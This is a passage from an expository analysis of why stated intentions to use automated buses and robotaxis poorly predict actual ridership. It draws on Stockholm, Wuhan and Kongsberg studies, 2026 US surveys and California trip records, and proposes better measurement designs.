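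Jeyaraj also found that studies had confused future use with current or past use. In *Intention in Information Systems Adoption and Use*, Jeyaraj, Dwivedi and Venkatesh give examples in which researchers asked people whether they intended to use a system and how much they had used it in the last six months, then modelled the intention as a cause of the use. The correlation in such data may be high only because existing users intend to keep using the system, so an operator cannot use it to predict how many new passengers will board.

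Psychologists have compared what people intend to do with what they actually do across many kinds of behaviour. According to McDermott (2016), a 2002 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so intention accounted for 28 percent of the variance in behaviour. In a group where half the people intend to do something and half do it, this correlation means that roughly three quarters of those who intend to do it follow through, and roughly a quarter of the others do it too.

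That correlation doesn't show how raising people's intentions would affect their behaviour. Conner and Norman treat this as a separate question in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, and answering it takes an experiment. Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), all with a treatment that strengthened intentions compared with a control group. On average, intention rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Sheeran and Webb use the same result in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) to show that a medium-to-large change in intention produces only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

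Suppose 20 percent of a control group would ride a new shuttle. If people's readiness to ride follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would raise that share to about 32 percent. A shift as large as the one in intention would raise it to 43 percent. The 32 percent may be too high, because the link between intention and behavior looked weaker in a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which McDermott contrasts with these experiments.

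Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for automated vehicles. Among the 30 German drivers of a Level 3 car, intention rose by about half a standard deviation. If the ratio held, that rise would increase their use of such a car by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### The Stockholm bus panel

Line 549 in Barkarbystaden, a new district of Stockholm, began running automated buses as a scheduled public service in October 2018. Each bus carried up to 12 passengers along a 2.5 km route at no more than 12 km/h. Because the service kept running, residents could act on their intentions, unlike passengers in a short trial. Researchers surveyed roughly 500 people who lived or worked along the route, in three waves about six, 11 and 14 months after the launch.

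Guo, Susilo and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Individual Perceptions on the Decision to Adopt Automated Bus Services*, reported the first wave:

| Answer in March 2019 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had ridden the automated bus | 123 | 24.3% |
| Had not ridden but intended to | 330 | 65.3% |
| Had not ridden and would not | 52 | 10.3% |

Nearly everyone knew about the bus, and 88 percent had seen it. But after five months of service, almost three times as many people intended to ride it as had ridden it.

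The researchers relied on riders' own reports of how often they took the bus, and those reports are inconsistent. When asked on how many days they had taken the bus in the last week, all 123 riders answered at least one. Anyone who had ridden every week since October would have made about 20 trips by then, but only four riders reported more than 15, and 109 reported five or fewer. The published answer options start at "one day", so riders who hadn't taken the bus that week probably had no accurate option to choose. Ticket records would have shown how often people actually rode.

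The intention question was also hard to check because it set no deadline. People could say that they intended to take a ride "in the future", and a resident who never rode could keep giving that answer. Only people who had not ridden could choose this answer, so researchers could not relate intention to use within the first wave and had to see what the same people did later.

Guo, Susilo and colleagues (2022), in *Word of mouth and behavioural intentions of the automated bus service*, used the panel and found no significant effect of intention on actual behaviour. They suggest a gap between intention and action. Since the panel was an online survey, "actual behaviour" was almost certainly self-reported rather than counted from boardings.

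An effect can be real even if a study finds it non-significant. With 500 respondents, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a simple correlation of about 0.13, but drop-out between waves and other predictors that overlap with intention reduce that chance.

A yes-or-no question about intention also cannot correlate strongly with riding when nearly everyone says yes but only a minority ride, even if the answers are sincere. Of the 382 people who had not ridden by the first wave, 86 percent intended to. If a quarter of the 382 had ridden by the next wave, and every one of those riders had intended to, the correlation between intending and riding would be only 0.23. A scale that separated firm plans from vague goodwill would have had a better chance of producing a strong correlation.

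Other papers on Stockholm's automated buses are about what keeps people riding. Zhao, Susilo and Pernestål (2022), in *The dynamic and long-term changes of automated bus service adoption*, analysed all three waves. At first, people were drawn to the service if they felt they had enough information about it. They were less inclined to continue if it was less comfortable, less frequent or slower than they had expected. Chee, Susilo and Wong (2021), in *Longitudinal interactions between experienced users' service valuations and willingness-to-use*, studied an earlier panel of 185 people at another Stockholm trial. They found that safety and travel time mattered most to users' willingness to continue soon after the launch, and that comfort came to matter most as users gained experience.

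In *Temporal patterns of user acceptance and recommendation of the automated buses*, comfort and convenience had the strongest effects on satisfaction and perceived usefulness, which raised people's intention to use the buses and recommend them. The researchers expect faster and more comfortable rides to increase use eventually. They may well be right, but the 2022 result from the same service is a reason not to treat higher intention as proof that use will rise. An operator who improves the seats should therefore count boardings before and after the change.

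### Ten choices on paper in Wuhan

A study of robotaxis in Wuhan appears to contradict the Stockholm result, but it measured "adoption" by people's stated preferences, not their actual rides. In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) surveyed 336 people in the city, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service, and report that intention was one of the two strongest predictors of adoption. For each of ten possible trips of between 4 and 18 km, respondents ranked a robotaxi, a taxi or ride-hailing car, public transport and a private car. The adoption score is the number of trips for which they ranked the robotaxi first.

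These questions are more realistic than a general statement about the future, because Cai and Wang took the times and prices from apps that people in Wuhan use. On one 4.7 km trip, the robotaxi took 19 minutes and cost 10.42 yuan, compared with 18 minutes and 12 yuan for the ride-hailing car. But respondents didn't have to pay the fare or wait at the kerb. Cai and Wang also describe their sample as actual users, but only 60 percent had ever used the service.

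The statistics don't support the ranking of predictors either. The standardised coefficient was 0.79 for "cost sensitivity" and 0.29 for intention, but their *t*-values were only 0.44 and 0.42. A coefficient usually needs a *t*-value of about 2 to count as significant, so either effect could be zero or negative. The model as a whole fits well, with a comparative fit index of 0.956, but a model can reproduce the correlations among the answers without estimating any single path precisely.

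The names of the two predictors are also misleading. People who agree with the main "cost sensitivity" item say they would keep using robotaxis frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis. They are stating an intention, and they are less sensitive to cost than people who disagree. The item with the highest loading on the intention factor is about recommending robotaxis to others, and Jeyaraj and colleagues give this kind of item as an example of one that doesn't necessarily measure intention.

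The answers to the separate questions are more useful than the model. About 80 percent of respondents were willing to try a robotaxi, 59 percent planned to use one regularly, and 36 percent would keep using one frequently if it charged taxi fares. Any of these figures could appear in a press release as the share of people who "intend to use" robotaxis. Baidu's booking records could show which figure is closest to actual use.

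### Intention as the best predictor available

Many researchers accept that intention is an imperfect predictor of use but regard it as the best one available. *The Innovativeness–Optimism Nexus in Autonomous Bus Adoption* (2025), citing European research, describes it as the strongest predictor of whether people actually adopt automated buses. The study's own survey of 313 people in China measured intention but not use. Its model explained 54 percent of the variance in intention, which is not evidence about who would ride the buses.

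Stated intention is still a reasonable measure before a service opens, when planners have no trips to count. Turner and colleagues found that intention was more likely to correlate with actual use than ratings of usefulness or ease of use were, so a researcher who can ask only one question should probably ask about intention. But the best predictor in a questionnaire can still be inaccurate. Intention can put residents in roughly the right order, from least to most likely to ride, and still give a badly wrong estimate of the number of riders.

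### Why people who intend to ride stay away

Some people accept automated vehicles but don't use them, often because the service doesn't run where or when they need it. *Beyond Safety* (2025) surveyed 43 people who had ridden the automated bus in Kongsberg, Norway, and 63 who had only seen it. The bus had been running for several years by then. Of all respondents, 86 percent thought riding it was enjoyable and 64 percent considered it a viable way to travel, yet operators reported low use. The researchers then interviewed students who accepted the bus but had never taken it, and analysed eight of the interviews. One student could walk to most places in town, and another had found that the timetable on Google Maps was wrong.

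The interviews are less helpful on what would persuade these students to ride. Seven of the eight said they would have more confidence in a bus that looked high-tech than in one that looked ordinary. They may be right, but this is another hypothetical answer from people whose favourable attitude had not yet led them to ride. Correcting the timetable would be a cheaper first step than redesigning the bus.

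Price has a similar effect, because people often state their intention while a service is free or subsidised. Cai and Wang put robotaxi fares in Wuhan at roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares, although in their 4.7 km example the robotaxi was only 13 percent cheaper. Someone who accurately reports a plan to ride every day at the subsidised fare may stop when the subsidy ends.

Habit is a particular obstacle for new services. Guo, Susilo and Pernestål found in *How Expectation and Perception Affects Public's Use Intention of Automated Buses* that people in the Stockholm panel who drove to work were less willing to commute on the automated bus. Even a driver who is willing to take the bus may still drive out of habit. UTAUT2 allows for this by linking habit directly to use as well as to intention.

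A general question about intention also leaves out the circumstances of a particular trip. Guo, Susilo and colleagues (2021), in *When and why do people choose automated buses over conventional buses?*, asked people to choose between the two under different conditions. They were more likely to choose the conventional bus for work trips, for long distances and when travelling with companions, and bad weather also made the automated bus less appealing. A resident can therefore sincerely say that she intends to use the automated bus and still take the conventional one when it rains or when she is travelling with her children.

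Intentions also change as people learn more. In the first Stockholm wave, 42 percent of those who had ridden the automated bus thought it took much longer than a regular bus over the same distance, compared with 23 percent of those who intended to ride. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but many of those who intended to ride would probably have found the bus slower than they expected, and the results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this discourages people from riding again.

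Other people act on their intention once and then stop. Three quarters of the Stockholm riders had taken their first trip just for fun, and only three of the 123 had taken it to get to work. Someone who meant to try the bus and did so has done what they intended, but that trip gives the operator no reason to expect another. A study that counts everyone who has ever ridden will therefore make intention look more useful for planning a timetable than it is.

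People also ride without having intended to. In Kongsberg the automated bus replaced a diesel bus, so passengers on the old route had a reason to board whatever they thought of automation. Jeyaraj and colleagues note that intention may be a poor predictor of use when people have little choice. Rain, a broken bicycle or a friend's suggestion can also lead someone to take the bus on a day they hadn't planned to.

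### How measurement weakens the correlation

Some of the gap is not in people's behaviour at all. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

*observed correlation* = *true correlation* × √(*reliability of intention* × *reliability of use*)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Suppose that intention and usual riding truly correlate at 0.60, the intention scale has a reliability of 0.80, and a week of trip records has a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation is then 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or 0.38, and intention appears to explain 14 percent of the variance in use instead of 36 percent. The correction that raised the correlation between enjoyment and intention in Trikala reverses this calculation.

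A trip record may contain every boarding and still be unreliable, because one week is a poor sample of how much a person usually rides. A regular passenger may be on holiday, or an occasional one may ride more than usual while their car is being repaired. Averaging over more weeks improves reliability in the same way as adding items to a scale, and the formula for Cronbach's alpha applies if *k* is the number of weeks and *r* the correlation between them. If single weeks correlate at 0.50, four weeks together have a reliability of 0.80, and the observed correlation rises to 0.48.

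Self-reported use is harder to correct. People forget trips or guess, which lowers the correlation with stated intention. But the correlation rises if they exaggerate their riding to match the plans they described, or tend to give high answers to every question. The formula corrects only for random error, so nobody can know without records which effect is larger.

A narrow sample lowers the correlation too. Suppose intention correlates with use at 0.50 among all the residents of a district, but a researcher surveys only people who signed up for a trial, whose intentions vary half as much. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation in the sample is:

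0.50 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.50² + 0.50² × 0.5²) = 0.28

Most volunteers for ride studies view automated vehicles favorably, so the correlation between stated intention and recorded use could be weak among them but stronger in the population.

These corrections help estimate how closely people's real intentions are related to their usual behaviour. They don't improve an operator's forecast, because the operator has to predict trips from the answers people actually gave, errors included.

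### An invented example with 1,000 residents

Prestwich (2015) describes how, in 1998, Orbell and Sheeran looked for the sources of the gap between intention and action. They divided people into four groups by whether they had intended to act and whether they had acted. The same division works for a new shuttle. In an invented example, 1,000 residents say whether they intend to ride it in the next four weeks, and the operator then records who does.

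| Invented figures | Rode | Did not ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to ride | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Did not intend to ride | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 25 percent of the people who said they intended to ride did so. Of the 170 people who rode, 20 (about 12 percent) had not intended to. An operator who took the answers at face value would have expected 600 riders, about three and a half times the actual number.

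Stated intention still helped predict who would ride, because 25 percent of the people who said they intended to ride did so, compared with 5 percent of the others. The correlation between intention and riding is low (0.26), partly because so many people said they would ride.

The correlation can be similar even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose that in a second invented town, 300 of 1,000 residents intend to ride and 150 of them do, while 150 of the other 700 also ride. The forecast of 300 riders is exactly right, although half of the riders had not intended to ride. The correlation is 0.29, almost the same as in the first town. A correlation alone therefore does not show whether the forecast was accurate, nor does an accurate total show that people did what they said.

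An operator needs matched records to fill in this table. With only anonymous totals, the first town's operator would know that 600 people intended to ride and 170 did, but anywhere from none to all of those 170 riders could have intended to. The anonymous trip counts that robotaxi companies publish are even less informative, because 170 trips could mean 170 people riding once or 17 commuters riding ten times each.

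People who let researchers link their answers to a travel card or app account may be keener to ride in automated vehicles than those who refuse. Comparing the two groups' stated intentions can test for this. The records also have gaps, since a free shuttle may not issue tickets and one person's app may book a ride for a family of four.

### Making stated intentions more useful

The first improvement is to ask about something that can be checked. Jeyaraj and colleagues criticise phrases such as "on a regular basis" and "as often as needed", which people can interpret in many ways. They recommend measuring behaviour later, over the period since people stated their intention. A question for the Stockholm line could be: "On how many days in the next four weeks do you expect to take line 549?" The possible answers should include zero. The operator would then count the days each person rode during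 those four weeks.

Such a question won't remove the gap, and it may give less favorable results than a general one. But it produces a prediction in the same unit as the records, so a researcher can measure how wrong the prediction was. If the line is meant for commuters, the question should also specify the trip to work.

People should also be able to say how sure they are of their intentions. According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022), strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones and are more stable over time. The questions that Jeyaraj and colleagues list include one on the chances in 100 that a person will continue to use a system, with options from zero to more than 90 percent.

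A yes-or-no question can produce a large gap between stated intention and recorded use even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 600 people each think there is a 55 percent chance that they will ride. All of them could truthfully say that they expect to, but only about 330 would ride if they had judged their chances correctly. Asking each person for a percentage and adding up the answers would give a forecast of 330. People do misjudge their chances, but the operator can measure by how much if it asks for percentages.

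Past behaviour is a useful addition to stated intention because it reflects routines that people may not think of when they answer. Before a shuttle service opens, researchers can ask residents how they made the trip last week, or check travel-card records. Someone who already takes the bus that the shuttle will connect with is more likely to use the shuttle than an equally enthusiastic driver. Once the shuttle is running, its trip records are better still, provided the analysis separates a first ride taken out of curiosity from later rides.

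Finally, an operator can use recorded trips to correct stated intentions. Suppose the 600 intenders in the first invented town consisted of 200 who would "definitely" ride, of whom 80 did, and 400 who would "probably" ride, of whom 70 did. The rates are 40 percent and 17.5 percent, and the rate for everyone else is 5 percent. In the next district the operator surveys another 1,000 people and finds 100 "definitely", 300 "probably" and 600 others:

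100 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.175 + 600 × 0.05 = 122.5

The corrected forecast is about 120 riders, compared with 400 if the operator had counted every intention as a ride. Most of the improvement comes from the records of the 170 riders in the first town, which were the operator's only source of rates.

The rates apply to a second service only if it resembles the first. They may not apply if the new route is slower, the fare doubles or there is already a good bus. Rates from the opening month also include people who ride once for fun. For a permanent service, it would be safer to use rates from the third or fourth month and check them again whenever the fare or timetable changes.

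## Following a whole population as robotaxis spread

Everyone in a ride study has agreed to ride, but in early 2026 only about one American adult in 20 had ridden in a driverless car. A national survey therefore mainly records the opinions of people who know robotaxis from the news or from seeing them on the street. Researchers who track national opinion over the years have to work out whether it changes because more people ride or for some other reason.

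### Four surveys from 2026

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran from 17 to 23 February. When asked how comfortable they would feel as passengers in a driverless car, 71 percent answered "not too" or "not at all", including 43 percent who answered "not at all".

The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey covered 8,567 adults in February and March. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that about 7 percent had ridden in an automated vehicle and that 81 percent knew companies were offering rides in them.

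The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between 20 February and 10 May. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines*, 5 percent had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with 28 percent who had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. In early May, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,112 US citizens for *Driverless Cars* (2026).

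| Source | What counted as a ride | Had ridden | Favourable answers about riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop (Pew) | Any ride in a driverless car | 5% | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat |
| Batur and Pendyala (Heartbeat) | Any ride in an "autonomous vehicle" | 7% | 24.7% very or somewhat comfortable riding alone |
| USC Schaeffer Center | A robotaxi ride in the past year, to get around Los Angeles | 5% | 9% rated robotaxis safe or very safe from accidents |
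| YouGov | Any ride in a driverless car | 4% | 29% would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger |

The headline share of people who were comfortable was about three times as high in the Heartbeat survey as in Pew's, mostly because the surveys counted different answers as comfortable. Pew's 7 percent leaves out the 16 percent who would be "somewhat comfortable". Including them brings the total to 23 percent, close to the Heartbeat figure and to the "fewer than one in four" that J.D. Power, a consumer research company, reported in 2026. The negative answers are harder to compare because the Heartbeat scale had a neutral midpoint and Pew's did not. Some of the 71 percent who answered negatively in Pew's survey might have chosen a midpoint if they could.

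The 9 percent in Los Angeles and YouGov's 29 percent are just as far apart, but in both surveys driverless cars received about a third as many favourable answers as ordinary cars did. People in Los Angeles gave low safety ratings to everything. Only 27 percent rated private cars safe from accidents, whereas 81 percent of YouGov's respondents would feel safe in a car driven by a person. Asking about a familiar vehicle makes this comparison possible and adds only one line to a questionnaire.

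Respondents to the Los Angeles survey also rated safety from harassment or crime. Robotaxis ranked second to private cars, with 23 percent of respondents rating them safe. Among women, 21 percent rated robotaxis safe from harassment, compared with 13 percent for Uber and Lyft. Among men, the figures were 25 and 23 percent. A single question about whether robotaxis are "safe" would have combined two nearly opposite opinions.

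### Who had ridden, and where

Five percent of people had ridden both nationally and in Los Angeles County, where robotaxis are a common sight, but the surveys asked different questions. The national surveys asked about any ride, ever, which includes a tourist's single trip in San Francisco, while the Los Angeles survey asked only about getting around Los Angeles in the past year. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the only one operating in the county, served just part of it. The survey's director, Kyla Thomas, told the news site LAist that this helped explain the low figure. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* adds that the cars did not go to the San Fernando Valley or any major airport, so many residents had no chance to act on a favourable opinion.

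The gap between Pew's 5 percent and the Heartbeat survey's 7 percent is probably too large to be due to chance with samples of this size. The wording may explain it, because "autonomous vehicle" could include a campus shuttle or a private car with driver assistance, and fewer people would call either of those a "driverless car". Batur and Pendyala asked only people who had said they had seen such a vehicle. This should have prevented some mistaken answers, but their figure was still not lower.

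### If a fifth of the country had ridden

Riders are much more comfortable than everyone else. In Pew's survey 40 percent of people who had ridden said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5 percent of people who had not. It is tempting to conclude that the public will come round as more people ride. To see what the figures imply, write *p* for the share of adults who have ridden, *R* for the share of riders who are comfortable, and *N* for the share of non-riders who are:

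*comfortable overall* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*N*

With Pew's numbers, this is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.75 percent, which rounds to the published 7. If the share of riders grew to 20 percent, the total would rise to 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 5 = 12 percent, assuming that riding causes the difference between riders and non-riders and affects new riders as it affected the early ones.

But perhaps riding changes nobody's mind, and comfortable people simply ride first. Then the total stays at 6.75 percent however many people ride, and only the division between the two groups changes. For example, half of the comfortable people who had not ridden by 2026 might be among the new riders:

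| | Have ridden | Comfortable among riders | Comfortable among others | Comfortable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| Later, if riding makes people comfortable | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Later, if comfortable people ride first | 20% | 22% | 3% | 7% |

In the last row, riders are still seven times as likely as others to be comfortable, although no one has changed their mind. A company could publish that gap every year as evidence that riding makes people more comfortable. Pew's results fit that explanation and the alternative, that comfortable people are more likely to ride, equally well, because the survey measured each person's comfort only once.

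If nothing else changes, acceptance across the whole population should rise by the share of new riders multiplied by the average effect of a ride on them. An effect of 10 points on 15 percent of adults would raise it by only 1.5 points. The measured change between two surveys as large as Pew's has a margin of error of about one point, and somewhat more after weighting, so even a useful effect could be hard to see in national figures. News, advertising or a crash could also easily move acceptance by 1.5 points, so a rise would not prove that rides caused it.

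The Heartbeat survey shows clear signs that riders differed from other people before their first ride. In the survey, 18.1 percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1 percent of people with some college or an associate degree, and 10.2 percent of men had ridden, compared with 4.1 percent of women. Men and people with graduate degrees were also more comfortable with the vehicles. The first version of the Heartbeat brief called education the strongest differentiator of comfort. The revised version found that 72 percent of riders and 21 percent of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone, and called experience the strongest predictor. Experience may be the strongest predictor, but part of that 51-point gap must reflect differences between the two groups that existed before anyone rode, and Batur and Pendyala do not report the gap among people with the same education.

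### Designs that separate the two explanations

Surveying the same people again would help most in telling whether riding makes people more comfortable or comfortable people are more likely to ride. Pew can do this because everyone in its sample belongs to its American Trends Panel. If 3 percent of them take a first ride in the following year, researchers could look up how comfortable those roughly 150 new riders were beforehand. If 30 percent had already been very comfortable, self-selection would explain most of the 35-point gap, but if only 5 percent had been, riding would be a much better explanation. A panel can't rule out a common cause, such as a friend whose praise made someone both more comfortable and more likely to book a ride.

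Researchers could estimate the effect of riding by offering a free robotaxi ride to a random half of a survey panel and later questioning everyone, including people who never used the offer. Suppose 40 percent of the people with an offer ride, compared with 10 percent of the rest, and 13 percent of the people with an offer are very comfortable afterwards, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The offer then caused 30 percent of people to ride and raised comfort by 3 points overall. If the offer affects comfort only through the ride, riding raised comfort by 3 / 0.30 = 10 points among the people who rode because of the offer. A study with about 2,500 people in each half would have a good chance of detecting such an effect.

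Researchers could run a cheaper study by comparing cities where robotaxis launch at different times. In August 2026 California's regulator allowed Waymo to expand to Sacramento and San Diego, and the company described the expansion as gradual, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Researchers could survey both cities before the cars arrive and again a year later, then subtract the change in similar cities that still have no robotaxis, just as they would subtract the change in a group of people who ride later. The result would measure the effect of the whole launch, including seeing the cars and following the local news, which may be what a city council wants to know.

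Comparing cities at a single time gives weaker evidence than following a population over time. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari, January 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52 percent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. Kothari calls this "a classic case of seeing is believing", but Waymo chose its cities, and people in San Francisco may already have been more open to robotaxis than people elsewhere before the first car arrived.

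### Trips that the regulator counts

Recorded use has grown far faster than any measure of opinion. Companies that carry passengers in automated vehicles must report to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* uses these reports to count 13,790,147 Waymo trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025, and finds that trips grew by an average of about 15 percent a month. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, lists 72,595 trips for December 2023, 541,378 for December 2024 and 1,257,187 for December 2025. The total for May 2026 was at least 1.45 million.

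Trips can grow 17-fold in two years while national opinion hardly moves, because a small part of the population takes them. The number of trips also depends on how many cars a company has and where it is allowed to drive them. Trips in California fell by a third between May and June 2025, from 875,592 to 583,262, because Waymo suspended its service in Los Angeles during civil unrest. In mid-2024, they grew by as much as 50 percent in a month, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco. People on a waiting list already want to ride, so dropping the list raises recorded use without changing anyone's opinion.

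The counts also leave out some rides. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2026) shows Waymo as the only company reporting since October 2023, when Cruise suspended service. According to the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Tesla runs its California rides under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, which doesn't require these reports, and Zoox reports to the regulator as a pilot and can't charge fares. The published files are also heavily redacted, and the monthly totals for 2026 are partial sums.

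Even the unredacted columns need checking. From March to April 2026, the number of trips rose by 4 percent but the number of passengers rose by 29 percent, so the average party grew from 1.26 to 1.56 people in one month. The jump falls between two quarterly filings, so Waymo probably changed how it counts or estimates passengers, rather than people suddenly riding in larger groups.

### Using trip counts to check a survey

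Trip counts can show when a survey overstates the number of riders. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports that 10 percent of US adults in an October 2025 Gallup poll said they had ridden in a driverless car. Pew found 5 percent four months later, so growth in ridership can't explain the difference.

Ten percent of U.S. adults is about 26 million people. Waymo counted roughly 14.5 million passengers in California from August 2023 through September 2025, counting people again each time they rode. In January 2026, California accounted for about 60 percent of Waymo's nearly half a million weekly rides. If the state's share had been similar throughout, Waymo would have carried about 24 million passengers nationally by October 2025, too few to reach 10 percent of adults even if nobody had ridden twice.

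The estimate is rough because Waymo began earlier in Arizona, and other companies and trial shuttles also carried people. But many passengers ride often, so the true number of riders must have been well below 24 million. Some of Gallup's respondents probably meant a private car that steers itself on the motorway while its owner watches. Pew's 5 percent, about 13 million adults, is more plausible. Those adults would have averaged nearly three boardings each by February 2026, which is possible if most had ridden only once or twice.

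Mistakes of this kind matter more when an experience is rare. If 5 percent of adults have ridden in a robotaxi and 2 percent of the others wrongly say they have, 6.9 percent will report having ridden, and more than a quarter of those "riders" will never have been in one. This makes any comparison between riders and non-riders less reliable. Asking people which company they rode with, and in which city, would catch most of these mistakes.

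### What receipts add

Unlike trip totals, receipts can show who is riding, because they record the same customers' trips over time. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses the e-mailed receipts of established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compares 268 people who first used Waymo's own service in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

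The first group averaged 18.6 Uber trips between January and June 2025, before any of them had tried Waymo. That was 72 percent more than the other customers. This is direct evidence of self-selection in behaviour, because the people who adopted robotaxis already used Uber more. The receipts don't measure whether they were also more comfortable with driverless cars.

A year later, the Waymo customers' Uber trips had fallen by 13.8 percent, almost the same as the 13.2 percent fall among people who never used Waymo. Their total rides with Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, while the other customers' total fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Waymo may have added trips instead of replacing Uber trips, or these customers may have been going out more anyway and tried Waymo for that reason.

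YipitData is a commercial vendor, and it describes the results as associations. The sample leaves out Waymo rides booked through Uber and people who had never used Uber much, so it is not suitable for estimating how many people in a city ride in robotaxis. A panel like this would be much more useful if its members also answered a few questions about comfort and intention.

### When measures move in different directions

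An operator that tracks only one measure of opinion may miss a change in another. YouGov surveys Americans about brands every day, and its 2026 article on the robotaxi company Waymo, *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, has the subtitle "Impression declines, consideration accelerates". In brand tracking of this kind, the impression score is the share of people who feel positively about a brand minus the share who feel negatively. Consideration is the share who would think of using it.

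The impression and consideration scores can easily move in opposite directions when a company becomes better known. In a hypothetical example, 20 percent of people like a robotaxi brand at the start of the year, 10 percent dislike it and the rest have no opinion. By the end of the year, 28 percent like it and 25 percent dislike it. The impression score has fallen from +10 to +3, although more people like the brand. If the people who like it are also the ones who would consider riding, consideration rises. An operator would be pleased with this result, but a city council might worry about the 25 percent who dislike the brand, so it is better to publish the positive and negative shares separately.

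Gallup's figures also diverged over a longer period. Between 2018 and October 2025, the share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 percent. The share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 percent, and the share who thought roads would be safest with only or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47 to 58 percent. Americans became more likely to expect driverless cars soon, but not to want or trust them, so a report that cited only the first figure could give the impression that acceptance was growing.

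Even willingness to ride depends on who the passenger is. In the survey Kothari described, about 30 percent of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. Questions about "a robotaxi ride" mostly measure what people would accept for themselves.

### People who never booked a ride

Unlike a passenger, who can cancel a booking, a cyclist can't opt out of sharing the road with a robotaxi, which often has no passenger. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars had a passenger for only about 54 percent of the miles they drove in California. During the remaining miles, the people sharing the street with the cars get no ride in return for whatever inconvenience or risk the cars cause.

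Most surveys find that people are about as wary of meeting a driverless car as of riding in one. In the Heartbeat survey, 24.7 percent would be comfortable riding alone in one, 24.5 percent driving alongside one, and 22.0 percent walking or cycling near one. In May 2026, YouGov found that 27 percent would feel safe as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars and 29 percent as passengers, up from 23 and 25 percent in an earlier wave of its *Driverless Cars* survey. These four-point rises may be chance, since the 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.9 points.

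The best comparison of passengers and bystanders comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who had encountered automated vehicles in real traffic. Of these, 376 had ridden in robotaxis and 435 had encountered them only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Eighty-two percent of the passengers trusted the vehicles to be safe, compared with 43 to 45 percent of the others.

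The figure for the whole sample was 61 percent, which the researchers describe as 4.7 times the national rate of 13 percent. That figure depends heavily on the share of passengers, who made up 46 percent of the sample. If they had made up 20 percent, the same answers would give about 52 percent. The figure among people who had never ridden, about 44 percent, is more informative. It is still more than three times the national rate, so living among the vehicles may build some trust even without a ride. Guirado and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to live in the Bay Area may have trusted the technology more to begin with.

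Passengers were also less likely to worry about a system malfunction (45 percent) than pedestrians and cyclists (63 percent), while about 55 percent of each group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. Guirado and colleagues suggest that passengers learned from experience that the system works, which would explain why only the concern about technology was lower. The same pattern could arise if people who fear malfunctions avoid booking rides, since worrying about other people's driving is no reason to avoid a robotaxi. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

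Researchers can measure change in bystanders much as they do in passengers. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied how trust and behaviour developed in 33 pedestrians who met robotaxis at junctions without traffic signals in a commercial operating zone. Larger samples of bystanders are also feasible. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analysed answers from more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh.

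Some opinions may not depend on contact with the cars. In the Heartbeat survey, 74 percent of respondents agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and people who had ridden were no less likely to agree than people who had not. Being comfortable with the cars is evidently different from wanting a say in how they are used. A resident may ride to work in a robotaxi every day and still want the city to decide where it can stop. Offering free rides will probably not reduce calls for regulation.

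The 74 percent probably overstates how strongly people feel, because few would disagree with a statement that communities should have a say. The statement also doesn't specify whether "a say" means a public hearing or a veto. YouGov asked a more concrete question and found that 31 percent would support allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, while 51 percent would oppose it. In the same poll, 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars. A survey for a city council could also cover who should decide about operating hours or access to crash reports.

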